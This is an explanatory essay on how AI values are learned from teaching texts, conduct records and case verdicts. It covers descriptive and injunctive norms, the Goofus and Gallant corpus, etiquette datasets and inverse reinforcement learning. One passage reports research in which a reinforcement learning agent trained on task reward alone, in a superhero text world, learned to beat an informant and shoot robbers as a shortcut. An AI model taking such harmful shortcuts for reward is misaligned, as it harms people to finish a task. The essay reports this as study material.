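# Norms as Taught and Norms as Practised in the Data Used to Train AI Values

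## Where value data comes from, and what "taught" and "practised" mean

Value data is the part of an AI system's training material that shapes which conduct the system treats as acceptable and how it behaves. Some of it consists of texts that tell people how to behave, such as children's moral tales, etiquette guides and professional codes of conduct. Some of it records what people did in a given situation, or how they judged someone else's conduct. These two kinds of data can disagree. A child may read in a story that one always stands up for an older passenger, then ride to school on a bus where hardly anyone does. A model trained on the story and a model trained on a log of the bus journeys could give different answers about what a passenger ought to do.

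### How a model learns values from examples

Most of these systems are large language models, which are functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that take in text and return probabilities. The simplest way to train one is with labelled examples. Each example pairs an input with an answer, called the label. The input might be "A man keeps his seat on a full bus while a pregnant woman stands beside him", and the label "unacceptable". A classifier, a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels, assigns each label a probability. The training program then computes a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. The penalty falls from 1.61 at p = 0.2 to 0.11 at p = 0.9. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over thousands of examples. ETHICS, a benchmark of this type, holds more than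 130,000 scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, utility and commonsense morality, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

That arithmetic doesn't depend on why an annotator (a person who attaches labels) chose a label. If seven in ten annotators mark the seated man's conduct unacceptable, the average penalty is lowest when the classifier gives "unacceptable" a probability of 0.7. This is true whether the seven were giving their own opinion or applying a rulebook they thought silly.

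Developers first train a language model on a very large body of books and web pages to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before it. This text needs no annotator because the next word serves as the label, and the penalty is the same. A story in which a girl stands up for an old man and her grandmother praises her makes the model slightly more likely to predict praise when another character does something similar. A newspaper column complaining that nobody stands up any more also has a small effect of its own.

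Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of that dataset consists of demonstrations, typically a user's request followed by the answer a good assistant would give. Developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request with the better one marked. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through these stages and found that fine-tuning on demonstrations gave them lasting values. Later training on popular preference datasets barely changed those values, because the preferred and rejected answers differ little in the values they express. The values did shift when the researchers built artificial pairs with a wider gap.

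One dataset can serve several of these methods. Each item in Moral Stories contains a norm, a situation, a person's intention, an action that follows the norm, an action that breaks it, and the consequences of each action. A developer could train a model on the norm as a sentence or on the norm-following action as a demonstration. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used the items to test reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The researchers hid the norm, reasoning that people seldom state it in real situations, and checked whether the reward model still scored the norm-following action higher.

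### Descriptive norms, injunctive norms and endorsement

If the penalty doesn't depend on what a label means, someone has to keep track of the meaning, and social psychology has terms for this. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) criticised the use of "norm" for two different things. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. People easily confuse the two because common acts are often approved of, but they motivate differently. A descriptive norm is evidence of what is sensible, while an injunctive norm motivates through the prospect of praise or blame.

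Their first experiment separated the two. In a hospital parking garage, 139 people returned to their cars to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper. When the experimenters had littered the garage, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground; when they had cleaned it, 11% did. If an accomplice had just drawn attention to the floor by dropping a handbill there, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. The experimenters switched between the two states every two hours, so society's disapproval of littering was the same in both. A second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, suggested that a single piece of litter on a clean path reduces littering (10%, against 18% with none), but the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, cites a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even one piece of litter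 could lead people to drop more. The effect of the surroundings is the more reliable finding, and it shows that recorded conduct can vary widely while approval stays the same.

Philosophers have described the distinction in terms of beliefs. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines an empirical expectation as a person's belief that enough of the relevant group conforms to a rule. A normative expectation is the belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may punish those who do not. On this account, a social norm exists where people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both expectations. A convention, such as which greeting to use, requires only the empirical one. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, equate descriptive norms with empirical expectations and injunctive norms with normative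 ones.

"Practised" is ambiguous, because what people do can differ from what others believe they do. *Behavioral contagion on social media* (Masur, DiFranzo and Bazarova, 2021) uses separate terms for the actual and the perceived prevalence of a behaviour. The researchers also ran into a confusion that Cialdini and colleagues had warned of, between what people do and what they approve of. After 576 people scrolled through the feed of an unfamiliar, simulated social network, their ratings of what its users did and of what its users approved of correlated so strongly (above 0.9) that the researchers merged them into one scale. People who know little else about a group may infer what it approves of from what its members commonly do.

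Endorsement is a person's own approval of an act or rule, as distinct from what they do and what they think others approve of. Bicchieri calls this a personal normative belief. A group's endorsements together make up its actual approval, so they differ from the injunctive norm only where people misjudge what others approve of. This happens often enough to have a name, pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of their peers would be.

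*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of about 1,500 young married men in Saudi Arabia, whose conduct, own views and beliefs about others' views all differed. Only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home, but 82% agreed that women should be allowed to. When asked to guess how many of the others had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, 92% guessed too low. A record of these households' conduct alone would wrongly suggest that nearly all the men opposed letting women work outside the home.

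A man may agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and a household may have other reasons for its arrangement. But the gap exists at least partly because men underestimate how much others approve. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered 500 men in Riyadh a choice between a gift card and a job-matching service for their wives. Of the men given no information, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who first learned how many others in the room supported women's work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, found largely the same underestimation, though questions about the effect on family life gave a different pattern.

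An early economic model by George Akerlof, which Gavrilets and colleagues restate, makes plain why conduct is an unreliable guide to endorsement. Let x be 1 if a person follows a norm and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the person believes in it and 0 if not. Write ȳ for the share of the group that supports the norm and π(x) for the material payoff. The person's utility is

u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

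where the constants A₀, A₁ and A₂ weigh material gain, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, and the loss of reputation. Comparing u(1) with u(0), the person follows the norm when

A₀[π(0) − π(1)] < A₁y + A₂ȳ

that is, when the cost of compliance is smaller than discomfort and lost reputation together. Somebody who rejects the norm (y = 0) still complies if the threat to reputation is large enough, and a sincere believer breaks it if compliance costs too much. An observer sees only x. And if people act on the support they imagine, as they do under pluralistic ignorance, a norm can survive with very few actual supporters.

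### Three kinds of source

The meaning of "taught" is fairly clear. A teaching text is written to tell people how to behave. "Practised", which researchers usually call "descriptive", is less clear because it covers both what people do and how they judge what others do. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023), a survey of 92 papers on morality in language technology, defines descriptive ethics as the empirical study of people's preferences for action and their systems of values and norms. Preferences for action show up in conduct records, which are data on what people did. Systems of values show up more readily in case verdicts, which are judgments on particular cases, such as forum votes, moderation decisions or court rulings. Someone who votes on a stranger's behaviour may never have faced the same situation, or may have done what they condemn.

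The existing datasets blur these lines. The Commonsense Norm Bank gathers about 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* reports that the corpus is meant as a "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI, and also that its release describes it as a record of participants' views and not as a standard. It holds opinions about conduct but no conduct. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday rules of behaviour tied to concrete situations, carries a score from 0 to 4 that, as *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) explains, estimates how much of the population agrees. That is an estimate of an injunctive norm, which is not the same as anyone's own endorsement. Vida and colleagues found that 61 of their 92 papers left their moral terms undefined, and that several projects which described their work as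 descriptive or applied ethics had built models that pass verdicts on new cases. (Research on labelling has further uses of "descriptive" of its own.)

The table groups some datasets by what a single entry contains. *C-VARC* (2025) presents one of them, a large corpus of Chinese value rules, partly because earlier resources draw mostly on English-language and Western settings. Another, Scruples, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites, collects a community's ethical judgments on 32,000 real-life anecdotes.

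| Kind of data | Dataset | What one entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching text | C-VARC | A rule of conduct |
| Teaching text | Moral Stories | A norm, with one action that follows it and one that breaks it |
| Conduct record | Littering counts of Cialdini and colleagues | Whether one driver dropped a handbill |
| Conduct record | Riyadh sign-ups of Bursztyn and colleagues | Whether one husband chose the job service or the gift card |
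| Case verdict | Scruples | A community's judgment on one anecdote |
| Case verdict | Longer commonsense items in ETHICS | A verdict on one story from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge personal disputes |
| Endorsement | Saudi national survey of Bursztyn and colleagues | Whether one man agrees that women should be allowed to work outside the home |

Teaching texts are the loosest fit, because researchers assembled both of those datasets for machines, whereas a comic such as *Goofus and Gallant*, which sets a rude boy beside a polite one, is written for children. The conduct records come from experiments on people and are very small by the standards of AI training. Endorsement is in the last row because it is the target to compare the other three against.

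### A seat on a full bus

In a moral tale, a pregnant woman might board a full bus, where a girl jumps up at once to give her a seat and a boy stares out of the window until he feels ashamed. This example is invented, as are the count and the thread below. A model trained on the tale is exposed to a rule without exceptions, because no passenger in it has a good reason to stay seated, such as a bad knee.

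An observer might record that somebody stood up on 40 of 100 such journeys, but the count doesn't show why people stood or stayed seated. Some who stayed seated were asleep or assumed a neighbour would move, and some who stood were mainly afraid of being stared at.

On a forum, a man writes that after a twelve-hour shift he didn't offer his seat to a woman, and she snapped at him. Most readers vote that he did nothing wrong, because she never asked for it. They are judging what he did in that situation, so their votes don't show that they oppose giving up seats in general.

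Researchers can ask people about the rule directly, but the wording of the question determines what the answers measure. In a survey of 1,000 customers by TfL (2019), London's transport authority, almost a third believed that they should offer their seat only if it was a priority seat. This is endorsement of a narrower rule than the one the girl in the tale follows. In YouGov's *Got a ticket to ride?*, 77% said that they would give up a train seat for a pregnant woman, which is a statement of intention. In YouGov's *The majority of Britons think we’re quick to thank and apologise*, 54% thought that most British people would not bother to give up a seat for an elderly or pregnant person, which is an empirical expectation in Bicchieri's sense. The polls used different questions and samples, so the differences between their figures are not meaningful. TfL also found that about one passenger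 in four feels awkward about offering a seat, which could stop someone who believes in the rule from following it.

A developer choosing among teaching texts, conduct records and case verdicts needs to know whether they encode different values or much the same values in different forms. Where they differ, the developer also needs to know which best predicts what people endorse when asked.

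## Moral tales and etiquette guides as training data

The case for training on teaching texts starts from problems with the alternatives. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) observes that nobody can list in advance every outcome a machine should avoid. Having a machine copy people is also difficult, because good demonstrations take a long time to collect, what the machine learns may not carry over to new settings, and a person can't easily demonstrate *not* doing something. Children's stories seem to avoid these problems. Authors write them to convey norms, so the stories should contain those norms. Readers can tell which character to copy, so the examples are already labelled. And some character usually behaves badly, so a model can learn from wrong conduct as well as right.

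These three premises hold better for some teaching texts than for others. The argument also needs a fourth premise, that what a model learns from a story applies outside that story. The evidence for this premise is the weakest of the four.

### A comic strip that labels itself

Frazier and colleagues used *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic about a rude boy, Goofus, and a polite one, Gallant, which has run in an American children's magazine since the 1940s. They took the text from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because social conventions had since changed. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns and labelled each sentence normative (in line with what society expects) or non-normative according to which boy it described, so they needed no annotators. About half of the 1,387 sentences were normative.

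They trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The best was BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by today's standards. Fine-tuning on the strip raised its agreement with the strip's labels from 61.4% to 90.8%.

Twenty adults matched the strip's labels only 81.8% of the time, but they had been told to consider whether each act would be surprising in its context. That is closer to a descriptive norm than to an injunctive one, whereas the labels mark what the strip's writers want children to do. The adults' mistakes fit this explanation. Of the acts they called normative, 92.5% were Gallant's, but they recognised only 76.8% of Gallant's acts as normative. Some of what Gallant does is probably better than adults expect from a boy of his age. BERT, by contrast, had been trained on nearly 700 labelled sentences from the same strip. Its score is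 good evidence that the strip's writers are consistent and that a model can learn their standards, but poor evidence that the model judges manners better than people do.

### From the strip to other stories

Frazier and colleagues tested their classifier on two other collections to see whether it worked beyond the one comic. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of ready-made plots for writers, and the other from fans' plot summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Neither collection has a character like Gallant to show which behaviour is good, so crowdworkers supplied the labels, again by considering what would be surprising.

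Accuracy alone is misleading here because the classes are uneven. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* items are non-normative, so a program that always answered "non-normative" would score 74% without reading any of them. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. Let TP and TN be the numbers of normative and non-normative acts that the classifier gets right, FP the number of non-normative acts it marks as normative, and FN the number of normative acts it misses. Then

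MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect classifier has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the labels has an MCC of about 0, however unbalanced the classes are. The table gives BERT's accuracy at each stage of training, with the MCC in brackets.

| Test set | Share of the larger class | Before fine-tuning | Tuned on the strip | Tuned on the strip, then on the new plots |
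|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus and Gallant* | about 51% | 61.4% (0.27) | 90.8% (0.82) | not applicable |
| *Plotto* | about 74% | 52.9% (0.10) | 74.1% (0.34) | 83.8% (0.54) |
| Science fiction | about 63% | 43.0% (−0.04) | 65.0% (0.38) | 87.4% (0.75) |

On accuracy, the strip-trained BERT only draws level with constant guessing on *Plotto* and barely beats it on science fiction. The MCC is kinder: it rises from near zero to 0.34 and 0.38, so training on the strip did carry over, though weakly. Another of the classifiers, an older type of neural network, illustrates how far the two measures can part. After extra training on *Plotto* it reached 74.8% accuracy with an MCC of 0.10, which means that it answered "non-normative" to nearly everything. Labelled examples from the new plots raised BERT's scores a good deal further, but those are the labels that a teaching text was supposed to make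 unnecessary. (Frazier and colleagues also give the 20 adults an MCC of 0.277 on the strip itself. The adults' other figures imply about 0.65, so this looks like an error.)

The test sets were also easier than the books and summaries they came from. *Plotto* has 1,462 plots, and the researchers removed the overtly racist or misogynistic ones, leaving 900. Five workers judged each remaining plot, and the researchers dropped any with more than one dissenter, which left 555. For science fiction, they picked 800 events by hand and kept the 445 on which all five workers agreed. There are decent reasons for each step, but the classifier was never tested on cases where people seriously disagree, or on prejudices that a writer in 1928 presented as normal. Those are the cases where it would be most useful to know how a model trained on a modern children's comic behaves.

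### Naming the lesson

In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) reused the same 1,387 sentences and added 819 of the pictures. A BERT classifier trained on the full set of texts reached 94% accuracy. On the smaller illustrated set, the best classifiers reached about 73% from the text, 72% from the pictures and 77% from both.

A shortage of data can't fully explain the drop from 94% to 73%. The number of training examples fell only from 832 to 655, and BERT reached 90.8% in 2019 with about 690. Perhaps the text of the illustrated strips depends more on the drawings, but then the drawings should have produced a gain of more than four points, which is about six items in a test set of 164. The 94% deserves some caution until someone explains the gap.

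A classifier might also do well by spotting unpleasant words. To check, the researchers ran an off-the-shelf sentiment model, which rates the tone of a text as positive or negative, and it matched the strip's labels 62% of the time. Neuman and Cohen (2023), in *AI for identifying social norm violation*, got a comparable result on Moral Stories. Simple rules based mostly on scores for shame, guilt, anger and embarrassment sorted its actions into normative and non-normative with 68% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. Tone therefore accounts for some of the classifier's 94% accuracy, but not all of it. The classifier could also be using other habits of phrasing peculiar to the strip, which this test would miss because the sentiment model wasn't trained on the strip.

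Al Nahian and colleagues concede that "normative" and "non-normative" are coarse labels, so they added a second layer naming the value that each act upholds or violates. They took the names from a taxonomy of 54 values that Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published in 2022 for identifying the values behind arguments, and narrowed the list to 27 by running the Kiesel team's classifier over the strip. They then recruited 150 crowdworkers to label 400 illustrated examples, with three people choosing three values for each. The workers' agreement was 0.54 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Different people often saw different values in the same act. For example, Gallant's studying before he watches television fits "be responsible" and "be compliant" equally well.

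This qualifies the premise that the norms are in the text because an author put them there. Readers mostly agree on which boy behaved well, but much less on what the lesson was. The same ambiguity applies to training a model on the strip. The studying example could make the model more conscientious or more obedient, and these traits lead to different behaviour when somebody in authority asks for something wrong.

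To get more consistent labels, the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a description of the scene, the action and whether the action followed or broke a norm, asked five times for the two best-fitting values, and kept the most frequent answers. In a sample of 100, human reviewers accepted at least one of the two values 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. Accepting a suggestion is easier than choosing from a list of 27 values, so the 93% doesn't mean the ambiguity is gone. A BERT classifier trained on the new labels picked the main value 53% of the time and one of the two 75% of the time. The strip itself supplies only the split between good and bad conduct, so the value labels had to be added.

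Al Nahian and colleagues prefer their corpus to larger ones partly because of where the larger ones come from. They cite Delphi, a 2021 system that makes moral judgments about everyday situations and was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. They argue that much of that material began on forums such as Reddit and may include inappropriate or biased examples, and that crowdsourced stories come from people with no expertise in teaching values. Professionals wrote every *Goofus and Gallant* strip to teach something specific, so a small corpus could plausibly carry a stronger signal than a large, noisy one, but the paper does not compare a model trained on the strip with one trained on forum data. A magazine's editorial staff will also have biases, and these are harder to see because the strip gives one verdict per act and does not show who would have disagreed. Frazier and colleagues had already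 acknowledged in 2019 that the strip reflects specifically American values.

### The strip as a reward signal for agents

The 2019 classifier was also used to guide agents in choosing actions. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and the reward normally measures only progress on a task. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, added the classifier as a second signal. They call it a normative prior, meaning a bias towards acceptable conduct that doesn't depend on the task.

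They built three small text worlds. On a playground, the agent gets ready for a match and can help or annoy its teammates on the way. As a superhero, it has to stop a bank robbery. Beating up an informant and shooting the robbers is quicker than asking questions and persuading the robbers to surrender. As a post office clerk, it earns reward for stamping forms and gives up possible reward whenever it stops to help someone.

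For each action, the classifier reads a short description and returns two scores, L₊ for normative and L₋ for non-normative. One version of the agent multiplies its task reward by L₊, and another multiplies it by the difference L₊ − L₋. A third version, which uses a technique called policy shaping, leaves the reward alone. It adjusts the agent's own score Lₐ for each available action a before the agent picks one:

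L′ₐ = Lₐ × (L₊ − L₋)

In the superhero world, an agent trained on task reward alone learned the violent shortcut. The two agents with multiplied rewards took the peaceful route almost every time, and the policy-shaping agent favoured it less consistently. In the post office, only the policy-shaping agent helped people to any extent, and it earned about 40% of the highest task score observed. Multiplying the reward was unlikely to work there because helping a customer earns a task reward of zero, which stays zero when multiplied.

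These results make the classifier look better than it is. The table shows its average scores for some of the actions, rescaled as probabilities.

| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Prompt robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
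| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier rated annoying and mocking people as more normative than not, by margins almost as large as the margin for helping them. It rated shooting the robbers slightly higher than persuading them, and it rated walking south lowest of all the actions in the three worlds.

The agents did behave better, but some of the improvement depended on how crowdworkers had worded the actions. The crowdworkers had written three descriptions of every action, and the researchers tested one of the agents on each set separately. In the superhero world, it strongly preferred peaceful actions under two of the sets and mixed peaceful with violent ones under the other. The 2021 paper also reports that the classifier was 83% and 85% accurate on new material without extra training, but in the 2019 results it reached that range only after extra training.

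### How researchers build etiquette datasets

Etiquette guides cover far more of the world than one American comic, but they have no character like Goofus to show which behaviour is wrong, so people have to label much of the text. In *EtiCor*, Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi (2023) gathered 36,347 English sentences about manners in five world regions from sources such as government-supported websites, tourist pamphlets, magazines and tweets. About 20% of the sentences opened with words like "Do" or "Do not", which supplied the label. The researchers labelled the rest by hand, with +1 for the general etiquette of a region and −1 for acts frowned upon there.

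The printed examples don't follow that scheme. A warning not to pour soy sauce directly over sushi is labelled +1 because the rule is correct, whereas pointing a chopstick at someone is labelled −1 because the act is rude. Other entries contain no norm. The statement that restaurants usually include the tip in the bill is labelled +1, while the statements that English is widely spoken in East Asian business and that Ethiopians shake hands slowly are both labelled −1. Here −1 seems to mean that the statement is false, not that anyone disapproves. A model trained on these labels learns injunctive norms, descriptive norms and plain facts as if they were the same thing.

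The premise about wrong conduct also holds less well for etiquette guides than it did for the strip. Guides mostly describe what to do, and 58% of EtiCor's labels are positive. Before fine-tuning BERT on the corpus, the researchers balanced the classes partly by generating negated versions of positive entries, so some of the training examples of wrong conduct were descriptions of right conduct with the meaning reversed. BERT then reached between 87% and 94% accuracy, depending on the region.

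Class balance also affects what the corpus can show about bias. Dwivedi and colleagues found that language models of the time did best on North America and Europe, where Delphi's accuracy was 78%, against 71% for India. They took this as a sign of Western bias. But 69% of the entries for North America and Europe are positive, against 52% for India. Delphi therefore beat a program that always answers "acceptable" by roughly 9 points for North America and Europe and 19 for India. Language models may well have a Western bias, but these accuracy figures are weak evidence for it.

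Dwivedi, Singh and Modi (2025), in *EtiCor++*, enlarged the corpus to 47,720 texts, adding Chinese, Russian, Māori and Aboriginal Australian customs, among others. They used only websites written in English, to avoid translation errors, and for the Middle East and Africa they left out practices very specific to certain religions and tribes. They also marked which norms are acceptable in every region. By their counts, 41% of the entries for North America and Europe are acceptable everywhere, compared with 19% of those for East Asia. This gap may reflect the choice of sources, since an English-language guide to Japan is mostly for visitors, who want to know what is different from home. A guide that Japanese parents use with their children would probably contain many more of the ordinary rules.

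*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) also starts from guide entries but turns them into short stories. The entries come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews in the communities it describes and is checked by community experts, religious leaders and academics. For each of 75 countries, the researchers first choose a label, which is "yes" for a story that follows a local norm, "no" for one that breaks it and "neutral" for one that does neither. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then writes a matching story that doesn't name the country, along with the rule that decides the case and a more abstract value behind it. For neutral stories, the model works from a norm of another cultural region. In one Egyptian example, Michael eagerly clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he likes the food. The label is "no" because the rule is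 to leave a little as a sign of abundance. After several rounds of automatic filtering, 2,633 stories remained.

Crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300. They judged whether the rule followed from the Atlas, whether the story was about the rule and whether the label was right given both, and on average they endorsed 84% of these links. They were not asked whether they approved of what Michael did. In a separate test, two graduate students who had the rule in front of them picked the intended label 95.6% of the time, while the best model tested stayed below 82%. This test measures skill at applying a stated rule. The stories add no evidence about whether Egyptians today mind an empty plate beyond what the Atlas's interviews provide.

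Some politeness is hard to put in a guide. *Taarof* is an Iranian custom of ritual courtesy in which, for example, a shopkeeper may refuse payment and expect the customer to insist. A guide can explain that such refusals happen, but telling a ritual refusal from a sincere one depends on the people, the tone and the moment. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), cites a finding that frontier models fall more than 40% short of native speakers in situations that call for *taarof*, because they default to Western directness. The survey also notes that research on politeness in these models has so far dealt only with language.

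### What teaching texts leave out

People write down the rules that they expect readers to break. A children's magazine has good reason to print a strip about interrupting but not one about shooting people, because its readers already know not to shoot people. How often a rule appears in teaching texts therefore indicates how often the writers think people need reminding of it, but is a poor guide to how much the rule matters. As expected, the 2021 classifier barely distinguished between shooting robbers and talking them round, because its training strips contained no bank robberies. The strips also leave out acts of no moral interest. Neither boy is shown just walking south, so the classifier had to sort walking into one of two moral categories without any relevant examples. Rao and colleagues' neutral label partly remedies this.

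The labels also don't show how wrong an act is. If Goofus takes the last biscuit in one strip and lies to his father in another, both acts get the same label, and a mistake about either carries the same penalty during training. Nothing in such data would lead a model to treat the lie as worse. The 2025 value labels don't fix this, because they identify the kind of value at stake but not how badly the act violates it.

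Like the boy who kept his seat in the bus tale, Goofus has no excuse. A good reason for breaking the rule would spoil the lesson, so writers leave it out. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their classifier, which judges one sentence at a time and can't use anything that happened before it. However, they proposed it as a complement to learning from people's behaviour. A set of simple rules may be enough as a default that other data can override, provided those data contain the exceptions.

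Conflicts between duties are the hardest gap to fill this way. Al Nahian and colleagues (2025) mention a strip that their model struggled with, in which a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera was bad and owning up was good, but a single label has to cover both. This is still a mild case, because the boy could have been both careful and honest. The post office clerk can't stamp every form and also help every customer, and nothing in *Goofus and Gallant* indicates how to weigh one duty against the other. Al Nahian and colleagues note that scaling the classifier's output up or down makes the agent more or less inclined to help, so whoever sets the scale decides the balance.

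## Behaviour as evidence of values

A log of what real post office clerks do would show how they balance stamping forms against helping customers, which *Goofus and Gallant* can't show. Conduct records also include passengers with bad knees, whom moral tales leave out. Acting on a value usually requires a sacrifice that praising it in a survey doesn't, such as having to stand after giving up a seat. For this reason, economists have often trusted the preferences they infer from people's choices (revealed preferences) over those people report when asked (stated preferences).

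A log contains people's actions but not their values, so a researcher has to infer the values by assuming how the two are connected. Researchers usually assume that people mostly choose what they value and otherwise make random mistakes.

### Reading values off choices

The agents in the text worlds received a reward and learned which actions earned it. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way: a program takes the actions as given and searches for the reward that would explain them. It needs a behavioural model, a rule connecting what people value to what they do. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action available, but a single lapse would contradict it. Many methods therefore use what *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as noisy optimality, in which people can take any action but are likelier to take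 the ones they value more. The standard version, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of choosing action a as

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ_b exp(βR(b))

where R(a) is the value of the action to the person and the sum runs over every available action b. The number β measures how reliably people pick what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the best option. This is the form for a single choice, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also uses. For a series of choices, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the usual version, which replaces R(a) with the total reward a person can expect after taking the action and choosing well from then on.

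The exponential has two common justifications. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes that each option has a fixed value, which people perceive with a random error. If the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) instead assumes that an observer knows only that a person's choices are good enough on average. Of all the patterns of choice with that average, the formula gives the most random one, so it adds no further assumption about the person. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models on pairs of answers.

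### When 30% stand and 90% approve

Suppose that passengers give up their seat on 30% of the journeys on which a pregnant woman is standing, and that 90% of the same passengers say people should. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With two options, the formula rearranges to

β[R(stand) − R(sit)] = ln[P(stand) / P(sit)] = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85

The answer is negative, so the formula implies that passengers value staying seated more. The calculation doesn't use the 90%. If a researcher treated the survey answers as choices, the result would be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.20.

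Adjusting β can't fix this. Halving β doubles the inferred gap in value between sitting and standing, but for any positive β, whatever people do most often is inferred to be what they value most. That inference is reasonable if their mistakes are random, because random mistakes make a preference look weaker without reversing it. It fails when something pushes most people in the same direction, away from what they value.

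R also combines everything that matters to a passenger. Let v be the combined strength of the reasons to stand up and c the comfort lost. With β = 1, the log shows only that v − c = −0.85, which fits v = 0 and c = 0.85 as well as it fits v = 2 and c = 2.85. A log that includes trips of different lengths can separate the two. If 60% of passengers stand on trips half as long, and the discomfort is half as great, then v − c/2 = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Solving the two equations gives c ≈ 2.5 and v ≈ 1.7. On these figures, passengers have reasons to stand, but the loss of comfort outweighs them on longer trips. But v still combines a belief that standing is right with a fear of being stared at, which Akerlof's model treats as separate motives. A researcher would need data from journeys on which nobody is looking to separate them.

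Some errors fade with experience. A newcomer to the city may not yet know how tiring it is to stand, or how pleasant it is to be thanked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* allows a person's estimates of reward to start out wrong. It requires only that the total error grow more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average error shrinks towards zero. Other errors persist no matter how often a person repeats the choice.

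### Temptation and habit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl may make things worse, because the guest might have been hoping that somebody would move it. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

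They argue that online platforms are in the host's position, even those that sincerely want to please their users. In their model, each user consists of two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" responds to the current item, and with probability p it carries the user straight on to the next. Otherwise a forward-looking "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v̄ from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability 1 − q that it has had enough and will gain nothing from further ones. As long as a visit is worthwhile overall, these assumptions give

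expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those consumed after the user would have liked to stop. The table uses invented values of v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items per session | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
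| 0.90 | 0.9 | 19 | −4 |
| 0.923 | 0.5 | 14 | 5.5 |

If a platform makes its content more compulsive, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions get longer but the user gets less out of them. At 0.9, the user's system 2 foresees the loss and the user stays away altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Session length alone can't distinguish the second row from the last, where sessions are just as long but the net value is more than five times as high because the user did want more.

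The model shows how conduct can mislead, but not how often. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, which is a judgment about which preferences count. In *I Should but I Won't*, a study of fair sharing, young children agreed that they should share equally, then kept more for themselves. The judgment is easy to accept in a simple case like this.

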